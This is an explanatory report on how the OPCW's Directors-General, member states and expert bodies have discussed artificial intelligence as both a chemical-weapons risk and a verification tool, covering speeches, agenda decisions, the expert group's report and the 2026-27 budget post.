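# What the OPCW's Directors-General and member states have said about artificial intelligence

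## Who speaks for the OPCW, and why does AI concern it?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an international body in The Hague. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), the treaty that bans developing, making, holding and using chemical weapons. The Convention opened for signature in 1993, came into force in 1997, and now has 193 member states, known as States Parties. In the past few years, the OPCW's leaders and member states have begun to discuss artificial intelligence (AI), both as a possible aid to someone who wants a chemical weapon and as a tool for the organisation's own work.

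For most of its history the OPCW, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, dealt mainly with stockpiles left over from the Cold War. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. That work ended in July 2023, according to *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* (2024) by Fernando Arias, the Spanish diplomat who led the OPCW's staff until July 2026. But people have continued to use chemical weapons. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), Arias named Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom among the places with documented cases in recent years, and noted that four countries remained outside the Convention. The OPCW's job is now largely to prevent new weapons from appearing, and new technology affects that job far more than it affected the destruction of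 old stockpiles.

### The bodies that decide

*Article VIII* of the treaty, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out who may decide what. It creates the Conference of the States Parties (the Conference), the Executive Council (the Council) and the Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat). The OPCW calls the first two its policy-making organs. The Director-General heads the Secretariat, which is the staff, including the inspectors.

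The Conference is the highest of these bodies. Every member state has a seat and one vote, and the states normally meet once a year. They adopt the budget, elect the Council, appoint the Director-General and may issue guidelines to both the Council and the Secretariat. Article VIII also requires the Conference to review scientific and technological developments that could affect how the Convention works, which includes AI even though the treaty doesn't mention it.

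States in the Conference should seek consensus on matters of substance. If they cannot reach it, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring them together. After that, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Procedural questions need a simple majority. In June 2018, a contested decision to have the Secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons passed with 82 votes. Orakhelashvili (2020) recounts Russia's complaint that 111 of the 193 member states had not supported it. The complaint has some force as a point about political backing, but the voting rule does not count absent states, so it does not require a majority of the whole membership.

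The Council is smaller than the Conference and meets more often. Its 41 members serve two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region, and they supervise the Secretariat between Conferences. Its voting rules are stricter than the Conference's. A decision on substance needs two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, however many attend, and a procedural decision needs 21. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they must treat it as one of substance unless two-thirds of them decide otherwise. In practice, the Council has generally worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. This gives a reluctant minority more weight than it would have under the formal voting rules.

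An ambassador who talks about AI in the Council or the Conference speaks for one government, or for a group of governments that have agreed on a text. That view becomes the OPCW's position only if one of the two bodies adopts it.

### What the Director-General can do

The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland succeeded Arias on 25 July 2026. Her term runs to 24 July 2030 (OPCW, 2025). There were eleven candidates, and members held ten rounds of straw polls before settling on her, according to the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025), whose ambassador chaired the Council during the selection.

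Article VIII forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government. The office-holder's warnings therefore do not represent the position of the Spanish or Swiss government, but they do not commit the member states either. The Director-General's power is mostly to bring matters to the people who decide. Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997), the Director-General has no vote in the Council but may speak at any meeting if the presiding officer agrees, may ask for the Council to meet, and may put items on its provisional agenda after consulting the chair. The Council can later remove those items, but it cannot vote on a proposal that costs money until the Director-General has reported the expected cost. Arias used the power to call a meeting in December 2024, four days after the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and briefed the Council on the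 chemical weapons that might remain there.

The Director-General also appoints the Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, after consulting the member states, and may set up temporary working groups on particular subjects after consulting the Board. Arias set up a group on AI on the Board's recommendation, and its mandate began on 1 January 2025, according to the record of the Board's meeting (OPCW, 2025). These groups give technical advice, and when Hotchkiss and Mousannif presented the AI group's results in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, they left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

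The Secretariat drafts the budget, the Council considers it and the Conference adopts it, so a new post proposed in the draft is only a request until the Conference adopts the budget. In the draft for 2026 and 2027, Arias proposed two new posts, one of them with responsibility for AI and data science.

In the same speech to the Conference, in November 2025, Arias stated the main limit on his office, which is that the Secretariat cannot formally take up a matter on its own initiative. Benin, Chad and Mauritania had asked the Council to seek clarification from Sudan about the alleged use of chemical weapons there. Arias said the Secretariat was following the reports but had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that it "has no authority to seize itself of any matter", which left the case with the states.

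He was speaking about Sudan, and the limit he described concerns action towards a state. The Secretariat can evidently study a subject without waiting for permission, since by the time he spoke it had already held an international conference on AI and set up the expert group. A Director-General who sees a danger in AI can describe it, gather evidence and ask the members to respond. But creating a new duty to report on the use of AI, or sending inspectors beyond their existing mandates, would take a decision by the states.

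### Banned, but not routinely inspected

AI poses a particular difficulty for the OPCW because the Convention bans far more than inspectors routinely check.

The ban depends on what a chemical is intended for. The OPCW's published text of Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps to types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, a chemical intended as a weapon counts as one whether or not it appears on any list.

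The rule is deliberately broad so that it covers toxic chemicals people might develop in the future as well as those already known, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the specialist blog The Trench. It also covers ordinary substances. Chlorine, for example, has wide industrial uses and is on none of the Convention's lists, yet attackers have used it as a weapon. The OPCW gives this example in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

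The OPCW uses the three lists, called Schedules, for verification. UK government guidance on OPCW inspections (2016) describes them as arranged roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 is for the chemicals of greatest concern. Under the criteria in the OPCW's guide to the lists (2019), a chemical can be added to Schedule 1 if it has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon, or if it poses some other high risk to the Convention, for instance because its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already on the list. States declare their activities with scheduled chemicals, and inspectors visit sites to check that the declarations are complete and accurate. The visits are cooperative, and inspectors do not treat them as investigations. The Secretariat planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and has a yearly target of 241.

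Suppose software proposes a toxic molecule that no chemist has described before. If someone makes it to hurt people, it is a chemical weapon. The definition of a toxic chemical applies regardless of origin or method of production, so it makes no legal difference that a program devised the structure. A company can lawfully make a small amount of the same molecule for medical research. A structure on a screen is not yet a chemical, but the Convention's ban on developing weapons applies before anything is manufactured.

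An inspector might never come across such a molecule, however. Some entries in the Schedules cover whole families of related molecules, so a new one might already fall within them. If it does not, states will not include it in their declarations of scheduled chemicals. The Convention also provides for checks on factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, but only at industrial volumes. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) copy, requires states to declare sites that made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year, or plants that made more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A molecule that exists only in laboratory amounts falls far below either threshold.

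The Convention requires the OPCW to verify compliance in the least intrusive way that works, and no inspectorate could visit every laboratory that handles something poisonous. Other parts of the treaty cover the rest, so these limits on inspection are not a loophole in the ban. Each state must make sure that all toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes, and must make prohibited conduct a crime. Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, declared or not, which the other state may not refuse.

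These safeguards depend on governments, however, and many have not passed all the necessary laws. Arias told the Conference in November 2025 that 131 states had comprehensive national legislation, while 62 had partial measures or none. A challenge inspection happens only if a state is suspicious enough to request one. The Schedules also change slowly. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records the first change to the Convention's Annex on Chemicals in 2019, twenty-two years after the treaty came into force.

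### Two sides of AI

Public worry about AI and chemical weapons dates largely from 2022, when drug-discovery researchers reported that software meant to find medicines could also propose toxic molecules.

The OPCW's expert group took up that worry in its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that AI is already changing parts of chemistry that matter to the Convention, including predicting how toxic a substance is and planning how to make it. The group warned that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise someone needs to design or modify a toxic chemical. It was also concerned about laboratories that combine AI with automated equipment, some of which can be operated remotely. Turning a design into a substance has traditionally taken practical skill that is hard to learn from a book. If machines supply more of that skill, past signs of weapons work may become less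 reliable. The group noted that these systems remain most common in advanced research settings, and its warning about them is mainly about what could happen as the technology develops.

The group considered both deliberate and unintentional misuse. People might undermine the Convention through ignorance, or by trusting an automated answer they lack the knowledge to check.

AI could also help the OPCW do its own work, and Article VIII requires the organisation to consider how it can use advances in science and technology for verification. The most obvious use is in handling declarations, where AI could turn old and new submissions into searchable data and flag inconsistent entries, with staff keeping the final judgement. It could also help inspectors prepare for a mission by sorting through satellite images and other public information, or help chemists identify a substance from the patterns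 that laboratory instruments produce. The OPCW group saw promise in training simulations of situations too dangerous to stage in real life. Simulated chemical plants and accidents could also help the chemical industry practise safety and emergency response.

Many of these tools are dual use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. Software that predicts toxicity might help someone looking for a poison, but it might also help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals that the Schedules miss, a use the group explicitly proposed. That would partly address the problem of newly invented molecules. However, identifying such a chemical would not bring it under routine inspection, because the Secretariat cannot add to the Schedules on its own.

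## What have Arias and Dallafior said about AI?

Arias spoke about AI regularly from late 2023 until his second term ended in July 2026, mostly in his opening speeches to sessions of the Council and the Conference. He repeated much the same warning, that AI makes it easier to think up toxic chemicals and may in time make them easier to produce, and that the OPCW's inspectors might not notice. Over time he also reported more practical work. Dallafior has had only a few months to set out her own views.

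### The first warnings

In October 2023, three months after the last declared stockpile was destroyed, Arias told the OPCW's Executive Council that AI could help chemical weapons re-emerge. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023), he said someone could use AI to design a chemical with chosen properties, such as high toxicity, or to find a new way to make a known weapon without the usual precursors, the chemicals it is made from.

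A new route would help a weapons programme even if the weapon is already in the Schedules. The nerve agent sarin and important precursors to it are listed, so unusual trade in those precursors can reveal a programme. A recipe based on unlisted ingredients would remove that clue.

Arias also expected AI to strengthen the OPCW's verification work, and he said the Secretariat was preparing an internal road map to guide later discussions. In the same speech he described a PhD student in the United Kingdom who had just been convicted of building a drone for the Islamic State group. Police found the drone in his bedroom, with a 3D printer and notebooks containing recipes for ricin, sarin and mustard gas. Arias did not connect the case with AI, but much of what he later said about AI touched on the danger from small groups with cheap equipment.

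In March 2024 he went further, warning in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2024) that AI could rapidly generate formulas for many new toxic substances. This might make the Convention's Annex on Chemicals, which contains the Schedules, obsolete and so threaten the Convention's purpose. He cited tests in which software had identified thousands of toxic structures in a few hours, apparently referring to the 2022 drug-discovery experiment.

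The general purpose criterion would still cover such substances, so the damage would be to the lists that inspectors work from. Experts whom Arias invited to The Hague the following month agreed that AI could already generate formulas for dangerous new chemicals, but that producing the chemicals remained very difficult. He reported this in July in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 106th Session* (2024). He also announced then that he would set up the expert group on AI. He repeated the point about the difficulty of production in his fullest speech on AI and again when he left office.

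### Berlin, Rabat and Brussels

Arias spoke most bluntly on 28 June 2024 in Berlin, where the German Federal Foreign Office had gathered 190 experts for a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction. According to The National, he told them "it is clear that artificial intelligence represents a high risk". He called it perhaps the most worrying of the new technologies and said that no one would be able to neutralise its dangers completely. He also said that AI makes existing weapons more precise and more lethal.

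Arias was speaking about weapons of mass destruction in general, at a time of open wars. "High risk" was his judgement about where the technology might lead, and in the same speech he said that people were only at the beginning of realising its potential. In the reported remarks, he did not estimate how likely an attack is or mention anyone who had used AI to make a chemical weapon.

The conference that the OPCW and Morocco held in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024 gave more attention to the benefits of AI. Its title referred to the role of AI in "advancing the implementation" of the Convention. The OPCW (2024) said in its invitation that the conference would bring together people from science, industry, civil society and government to look at the subject as a whole. The OPCW (2024) and Morocco's national authority for the Convention counted 200 attendees, while Arias later spoke of more than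 160 participants from 46 member states. MAP, the Moroccan news agency, reported more than 140 foreign participants and 40 member states. Both counts of states are between a fifth and a quarter of the OPCW's membership.

Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, opened the conference with Arias. According to MAP, he said AI could improve declarations and data analysis, and so build trust between states. He also proposed more resources for the Scientific Advisory Board, partly to keep AI from widening the gap between richer and poorer countries.

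Three weeks later in Brussels, Arias gave the most detailed account of his own thinking. In his *Keynote Speech by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias* (2024), he listed eight areas in which AI would affect the organisation. Only one was the design of new molecules. Most of the others had to do with making, hiding or delivering a chemical:

- automated laboratory equipment, and "cloud laboratories", where customers run experiments remotely;
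- 3D printers that use AI to produce laboratory equipment;
- nanotechnology, which could shrink laboratories and make illegal ones harder to find;
- drones that deliver toxic chemicals more efficiently, and cheaper ways to turn chemicals into weapons and release them autonomously.

The remaining area was disinformation, which he feared could confuse people about sensitive parts of the OPCW's work.

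Arias told the Brussels audience that producing a new chemical still took considerable money, special equipment and expertise, which made it extremely difficult for anyone other than a state. But he predicted that AI would "soon" put production within reach of more people, though he said he did not know when. His only evidence for the timing was the speed at which AI was developing.

Later that month, he said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024) that the Rabat meeting had helped identify parts of the Secretariat's work that could benefit from responsible use of AI, and had informed discussion of the risks.

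### 2025 and 2026

By March 2025, much of what Arias said about AI was a progress report. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2025) covers the start of the expert group's work, trials of AI tools in the Secretariat's everyday processes and the possibility of another AI conference. Arias said these steps were essential to avoid the OPCW being caught unprepared.

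In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (July 2025), Arias recalled the attack of 20 March 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway. He said the cult had lacked technology that is now widely available. He wondered how many people might have died if the cult had used modern drones, or better methods for producing known chemicals and designing new ones, all enhanced by AI.

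No one can answer that question, but the example helps identify how AI could be dangerous. Sarin was already a well-known weapon in 1995, so software that invents molecules would not have given the cult what it lacked, but help with production and delivery might have.

Arias had just come back from Shanghai, where the OPCW and the Chinese government held a workshop on AI and chemical safety and security from 17 to 20 June. It was the OPCW's first training programme on the subject. He described it as a way to make sure all member states have access to knowledge about new technology and can use it to meet their obligations.

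In October 2025 Arias told the Council that the threat to the norm against chemical weapons was growing in ways the Convention's drafters had not foreseen. His remarks on AI in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) were mostly an update on the expert group, before he turned to drones. His November speech to the Conference, as published by the OPCW, also warned about misuse and then listed activities.

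By March 2026, Arias was giving drones more attention than AI in some respects. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he said the Secretariat remained alert to the misuse of both, but he devoted a further paragraph to drones and announced a technical workshop on them. On AI, he mainly directed states to the expert group's report, which the Scientific Advisory Board had yet to formally adopt and he had yet to endorse.

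Arias's farewell interview, Diplomat Magazine's *Reflections on Eight Years of Collaborative Work* (2026), had appeared by mid-June 2026. He said that people could now generate formulas for extremely toxic new chemicals quickly, easily and cheaply, but that making the chemicals was still complicated "for the time being". He also said that a 3D printer can make equipment locally, out of sight of the controls on international trade, and that an automated laboratory needs few staff, so fewer people could leak what it is doing.

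The table lists nine of his opening statements in order. Document numbers beginning with EC belong to the Council, and those beginning with C belong to the Conference.

| Date | Document | Main point on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2023 | EC-104/DG.29 | AI could help design toxic chemicals and avoid listed precursors |
| 5 March 2024 | EC-105/DG.15 | New formulas could make the Annex on Chemicals obsolete |
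| 9 July 2024 | EC-106/DG.21 | Experts find design possible, production still very difficult |
| 25 November 2024 | C-29/DG.17 | Results of Rabat; four research ideas selected for funding |
| 4 March 2025 | EC-108/DG.16 | Secretariat testing AI tools and in need of AI expertise |
| 8 July 2025 | EC-109/DG.25 | Modern technology might have made the Tokyo attack worse |
| 7 October 2025 | EC-110/DG.21 | Expert group's progress; growing attention to drones |
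| 24 November 2025 | C-30/DG.17 | Misuse of AI a concern; response depends on resources |
| 10 March 2026 | EC-111/DG.15 | Expert report available; AI platform tracks new technology |

AI was a small part of these speeches. He named it in 4 of the 45 paragraphs of his November 2025 statement, and two of those mentions were brief references to training, while Syria took up 15 paragraphs. In March 2026 he named AI in 3 of 34. He may still have thought it important, since an opening statement has to cover everything from inspections to the building's perimeter fence. But someone who had read only the Berlin quotations would overestimate how much attention he gave AI.

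### How strong is his argument?

Taken together, Arias's and Dallafior's statements amount to an argument that new technology makes it easier to produce toxic chemicals, and that inspections do not cover all of those chemicals. They therefore want the OPCW to study and use AI, and the member states to provide the money and make any necessary decisions.

Arias had good support for what he said about the barriers to design, but much less for what he said about the barriers to production. His descriptions of production changed little. He called it "very difficult" in July 2024, "extremely difficult" for non-state groups that November and "complicated" in the 2026 interview. The last word is milder, but it is unclear whether he meant anything by the change. About nineteen months after he told the Brussels audience that production would soon become easier, he still described this as a future development.

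Arias's claims about the limits of inspection were better supported, although his best examples did not involve AI. In November 2025 he told the Conference about riot control agents such as the tear gas CS. States must declare the agents they hold for law enforcement but don't have to accept regular inspections, so the Secretariat cannot verify that the agents are kept only for that purpose. He then said that scientific progress allows people to develop and produce toxic chemicals without any verification by the Secretariat, and urged states to treat this as a priority. Later in the speech he said that new technologies had made fentanyl and other dangerous synthetic opioids faster, easier and cheaper to produce, and that this threatened the verification regime.

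He did not name AI in either passage. The gap in inspection already exists, and AI could widen it. His case therefore depends less on predictions about AI than it first appears, and a measure aimed only at AI would leave much of the problem in place.

The Convention's ban looks more robust than its lists of chemicals, the Schedules. In February 2026 five European governments told Arias they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin from a South and Central American frog is not in the Schedules. Chemists have synthesised it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but gave up on it as a medicine because it was too toxic. Arias replied that the ban still applied, whether the toxin came from an animal or a laboratory.

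In his farewell interview, Arias described the Convention as resilient and technically sound, even if its text was "showing its age". He thought political tensions made substantial amendments extremely difficult, and expected more technical changes to the Schedules, like the one that added novichok nerve agents after a poisoning in 2018. This position was more modest than his warning of March 2024. But adding chemicals to a list works best for substances already identified as threats, and would be a slow way to respond to software that can propose thousands in a few hours.

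### What he did and what he asked of states

Arias could take some steps on AI on his own authority. In June 2024 the Secretariat launched the AI Research Challenge, which invited member states to propose ways the OPCW could use AI. It received 22 submissions and selected four for funding as proofs of concept, small projects that test whether an idea works. Arias expected results in early 2026. The challenge was intended to find benefits for the OPCW, not to measure how easily someone could misuse AI.

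In 2025 the Secretariat also introduced a horizon-scanning platform at its Centre for Chemistry and Technology, the OPCW's laboratory and training site. The platform uses AI to follow scientific publications, patent applications and technology news. Arias linked it to tests of new equipment that might help inspectors. Nothing in his description suggests that it searches for secret weapons programmes. He said in the farewell interview that AI was already improving the centre's laboratory capabilities and had uses in inspections, investigations and sample analysis.

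Even these initiatives relied on governments' money. The European Union and the United Kingdom paid for the research challenge, and The National reported that Qatar, China, Germany, Spain and South Korea would finance the initiative in Rabat. In Brussels, Arias said that the OPCW could not adopt countermeasures without enough staff, money and equipment. In March 2025 he told the Council that AI expertise and tools would require more resources. By July he was planning to pay for new expertise by reallocating existing funds, and his draft budget that autumn included a post partly devoted to AI.

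He also told the Council in October 2025 that verification alone could not protect people from non-state groups, and that states needed strong national laws and proper security for chemicals. In July he had called for more training and assistance programmes to help the Secretariat and member states anticipate new threats.

He was much less specific about the decisions that the OPCW itself might take on AI. In November 2024 he spoke of states adopting the necessary decisions "when ripe". A year later he encouraged them to use their regular discussions of emerging technologies to prepare "any decisions deemed appropriate". He may have been careful not to pre-empt the governments he served, but after two years of warnings he had explained the problem clearly without proposing a particular rule for them to accept or reject.

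### Dallafior's first months

Dallafior was Switzerland's ambassador to Finland when the Conference appointed her in November 2025, with no objections, according to China Daily. When Arias raised AI with the Council in October 2023, he had a road map in preparation. Dallafior now has a completed expert report, a scanning platform and a set of research projects, and member states have heard the basic warning many times.

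On 1 September 2026, about five weeks after taking office, Dallafior sent video remarks to a workshop in Hangzhou, China. Her first regular Council session followed in October and her first Conference in November. On 24 November she spoke in The Hague about Syria. In *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report for the Syrian state news agency, Ibrahim (2026) presented her remarks as praise for the new authorities.

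Those remarks don't show what Dallafior thinks about AI. Syria also took up a third of Arias's last opening statement to the Conference, even though he was clearly concerned about AI at the time. Dallafior is four months into a four-year term, so it is too early to say whether she is more or less worried about AI than Arias was, or whether she will ask states for something more definite than he did.

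## What have member states said and decided about AI?

The clearest decision member states have made about AI is a procedural one, to have the Council discuss "emerging technologies" at every regular session. The Conference has also adopted a budget that almost certainly includes a post for an AI adviser. But at four sessions from July 2025 to March 2026, the two bodies heard 49 statements on emerging technologies and took no decision under that heading.

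### How AI reached the agenda

The Council discussed AI at its session of 9 to 12 July 2024 under "Any other business" rather than as a separate agenda item, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 106th Session of the Executive Council* (2024). Delegates had a Secretariat paper on the experts' meeting that Arias had called that spring. Arias and fifteen delegations, including the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Russia, made statements. The Council then decided to include emerging technologies on the agenda of all its future regular sessions.

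It is unclear who proposed this. The session report records the decision in one sentence, without a sponsor or document number. Germany had a strong interest in the subject. It had hosted the Berlin conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction less than two weeks earlier, and it described the conference to the Council at the July session (Germany, 2024). In October its ambassador welcomed the new item in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Thomas Schieb, Permanent Representative of Germany* (Schieb, 2024), but other delegations may have had the idea first.

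The item covers more than AI. Schieb's list in October 2024 also included new techniques for designing molecules, the growing overlap between chemistry and biology, and advances in manufacturing. The Secretariat has since also used the item to report on chemical forensics, the study of samples for clues about where a chemical came from and who made it.

The July 2024 decision applies only to the Council. The Conference approves its own agenda each year from a provisional version drawn up by the Council. Emerging technologies was item 21 of 28 on the Conference's agenda in November 2025. Several other items were listed with an earlier Conference decision as their basis, but this one was not, so its place may be less secure than on the Council's agenda.

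### What the session reports record

In OPCW session reports, to "note" a paper is to record that members have received it, without endorsing its contents. A formal decision usually has its own number and date. The Council and the Conference have mostly neither noted papers on emerging technologies nor made formal decisions about them. For example, the entry in the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) records only that the Secretariat circulated a paper on the Rabat conference and briefed members on the AI expert group, and that ten delegations made statements.

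Three later OPCW reports follow the same pattern: the *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), the *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) and the *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The table compares them with the two 2024 sessions that began the discussion. It omits the Council's March 2025 session. A statement made on behalf of a group of countries counts as one statement.

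| Session | What the Secretariat provided | Statements | Decision under the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, July 2024 | Paper on the experts' meeting | 15 | Emerging technologies to be on every regular agenda |
| Council, October 2024 | The same paper | 18 | None |
| Council, July 2025 | Paper on Rabat; briefing on the AI group | 10 | None |
| Council, October 2025 | Paper on the Shanghai workshop; briefing on the AI and forensics groups | 7 | None |
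| Conference, November 2025 | Papers on Rabat and Shanghai | 14 | None |
| Council, March 2026 | Briefing on the AI and forensics groups | 18 | None |

The Council can act quickly when enough governments want it to. On 8 October 2025, at the session with only seven statements on emerging technologies, it adopted a decision on destroying any remaining chemical weapons in Syria. Fifty-three states had sponsored the draft, dated 29 September, and Arias reported on the cost a week later. China and Iran dissociated themselves from the decision, meaning they let it pass but put on record that they did not share the consensus.

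Other proposals have stalled in the Council, which deferred a 2019 draft on the rules of procedure of the OPCW's financial advisory body in July 2024 and again in July 2025. The entries on emerging technologies mention no draft decision, so states have not yet had to take sides on AI.

Member states have not set up the usual arrangements for negotiating on AI. For several subjects, the Council appoints a facilitator, a diplomat who consults delegations between sessions and reports back. The facilitators who reported in October 2025 and March 2026 covered subjects such as national legislation and protection against chemical weapons, but none covered emerging technologies. A working group on terrorism, open to all member states, regularly briefs the Council. The group on AI consists of scientists, who can advise but cannot negotiate for governments.

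The discussion of AI has been calm. No state exercised its right of reply under emerging technologies in any of the six sessions, while Ukraine and Russia did so during the Council's debates on chemical terrorism in October 2025 and March 2026. This may reflect real agreement, but states can also agree more easily when they have no text to accept or reject.

### Where governments agree and differ

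The governments whose positions are clearest agree that AI is both a danger and a tool, and they support the expert group. South Korea's statement to the Conference in November 2025, *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, is typical. South Korea said that AI is useful for peaceful chemistry and verification but could also create new risks. It looked forward to the group's recommendations and asked for nothing further on AI.

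The European Union was more specific at the Council in March 2026. In *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026), the ambassador of Cyprus, speaking for the EU, called for experts to continuously monitor AI research and its applications. He wanted all member states to take part in the OPCW's work on AI, with contributions from outside experts and civil society. The EU offered more voluntary funding to inform "future policy discussions and decisions". This suggests that it expects states to decide something eventually, but it did not propose what. Thirteen other countries, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the statement.

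Including civil society is contentious. Germany submitted a paper on the subject in 2023, and the Council was still holding consultations about it in October 2024, according to the OPCW report of that month's session.

Germany has probably put the most effort into the agenda item. In March 2025 it asked for the expert group to brief the Council regularly, and by July the Secretariat was giving such briefings on the group's behalf. That month Germany's deputy representative argued that the OPCW, as a technical organisation, must keep adapting to faster scientific change if it is to verify compliance (Korczynski, 2025, *Statement by Dr Nikolaus Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*).

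Korczynski returned to the subject in March 2026, saying in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (Korczynski, 2026) that AI could find patterns people would otherwise miss, both in the Secretariat's own data and in public information. Germany also wanted careful monitoring of the risks in the chemical sector and looked forward to "concrete steps" by the Secretariat. Four months earlier, Arias had urged states to use their discussions to prepare any decisions they thought necessary. The two requests are compatible, since the Secretariat can train staff while governments consider new rules. But if the Secretariat and governments each leave the next step to the other, the practical work will go ahead without new rules.

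Qatar has called for clear international standards for the safe and responsible use of new technologies. The Embassy of Qatar in The Hague's *Qatar Stresses Importance of Technology in Preventing Chemical Weapons Use* reports the speech, made in July 2025, the month after the Shanghai workshop. In it, the Qatari representative, Mr Al-Mulla, also warned that people might misuse these technologies to develop or hide prohibited weapons. The Secretariat cannot deliver such standards alone, because governments would have to negotiate them. The EU, German and South Korean statements contain no comparable request.

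The United Kingdom addressed AI in its general statement in March 2026. Its ambassador welcomed the Scientific Advisory Board's recommendations on emerging technologies (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

Some countries care more than others about access to technology. Morocco's foreign minister warned in Rabat that AI could widen the gap between richer and poorer states. Al-Mulla praised the OPCW's workshop with China, which offered training to member states. The EU and Germany also mentioned training, but Germany's examples were more about the Secretariat's staff and tools.

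The positions of other major powers are harder to determine because the session reports name the speakers but omit what they said. The reports therefore provide no basis for claiming that the United States opposes new rules on AI or that Russia wants them. China, India and Morocco spoke on AI or emerging technologies at all six sessions in the table. The United States spoke at the five Council sessions, but not under the Conference item. Russia spoke at four of the six, attending the Council as an observer because it has no seat there. China, India, Algeria and Bangladesh submitted written statements under the item in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026), so interest extends well beyond Europe.

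In November 2025 China told the Conference that geopolitics was making the OPCW more political and divided, and that this threatened the tradition of deciding by consensus, according to Xinhua's *China calls for multilateralism in ban on chemical weapons* (2025). China was talking about the organisation in general, but it would presumably make the same complaint if other states tried to pass a rule on AI by a vote.

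### What civil society asked for

In November 2025, 132 non-governmental organisations attended the Conference and eleven gave presentations to delegates. One was AiXist, a consortium concerned with AI and existential risks (those to humanity's survival or long-term future). In a joint statement, the AiXist Consortium (2025) called for "proactive measures" under the Convention and by the OPCW against threats from AI. It also said that AI could improve verification, monitoring and prevention within the OPCW's existing mandates.

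The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic research programme on chemical and biological weapons, also spoke. The OPCW report lists the speakers but not what they asked for, so it does not show whether the programme raised AI. It also records no answer from states to the eleven organisations. Four months later the EU called for input from civil society, which was sympathetic but was not a reply to AiXist's demand for measures.

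### The expert group and its report

Governments have mostly left the technical questions to the Temporary Working Group on AI, which Arias set up in December 2024. Dr Müller-Buschbaum, the German member of the Scientific Advisory Board, chaired it. The group's terms of reference, set out in OPCW slides, cover what AI can and cannot do, how the OPCW might use it, how to govern it responsibly, and what signs might reveal misuse. The group also asked what people can do now that was impossible before. This is a useful question because much of what AI offers chemists is doing familiar work faster.

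The group divided into four subgroups, whose leaders came from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria. One dealt with predicting, synthesising and producing chemicals, and another with curating and protecting data. A third studied ways of combining data from different sources, and the fourth studied simulation and training. The group issued reports on three meetings before its final report, which the OPCW published in March 2026.

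In the OPCW report's acknowledgements, the members say they based their recommendations mainly on contributions from outside speakers. The report is therefore best read as a broad survey of expert knowledge. It is weaker evidence of how much a particular AI system would help someone trying to make a weapon, because measuring that takes controlled tests.

Korczynski counted sixteen key recommendations to the OPCW. By his account, they include:

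- following developments in AI and watching for risks to the Convention;
- building partnerships with people who work in AI and in chemistry;
- training the OPCW's staff to use AI tools;
- developing AI tools that detect chemicals.

Most of this is work for the Secretariat. States would have to pay for it, and some would need to share expertise, but nothing in Korczynski's summary would oblige a government to declare its use of AI or admit inspectors to a new kind of site. That helps explain why the recommendations were easy to welcome. Carrying out the items he described would improve the OPCW's knowledge and equipment but would not change its powers.

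The EU and Germany welcomed the report in March 2026. As Arias had told the OPCW Council, the Board had not yet formally adopted it and he had not yet endorsed it.

The Board's session report normally goes to the Council with a written response from the Director-General, and the Council notes the response. In 2025 the Board's report was dated 4 April, Arias responded on 10 June, and the Council noted his response in July. On the same timetable, a response to the AI recommendations would have reached the Council at its 7 to 10 July 2026 session, about two weeks before Arias left office. It is unclear whether the Board adopted the report by then, or whether Arias or Dallafior has formally accepted its recommendations.

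### The AI post

The budget is the only place where states have apparently agreed to pay for something specific on AI. In October 2025, the Council considered Arias's draft budget for 2026 and 2027, which included a proposed AI post, and sent it to the Conference with a recommendation. The Conference adopted the budget on 25 November.

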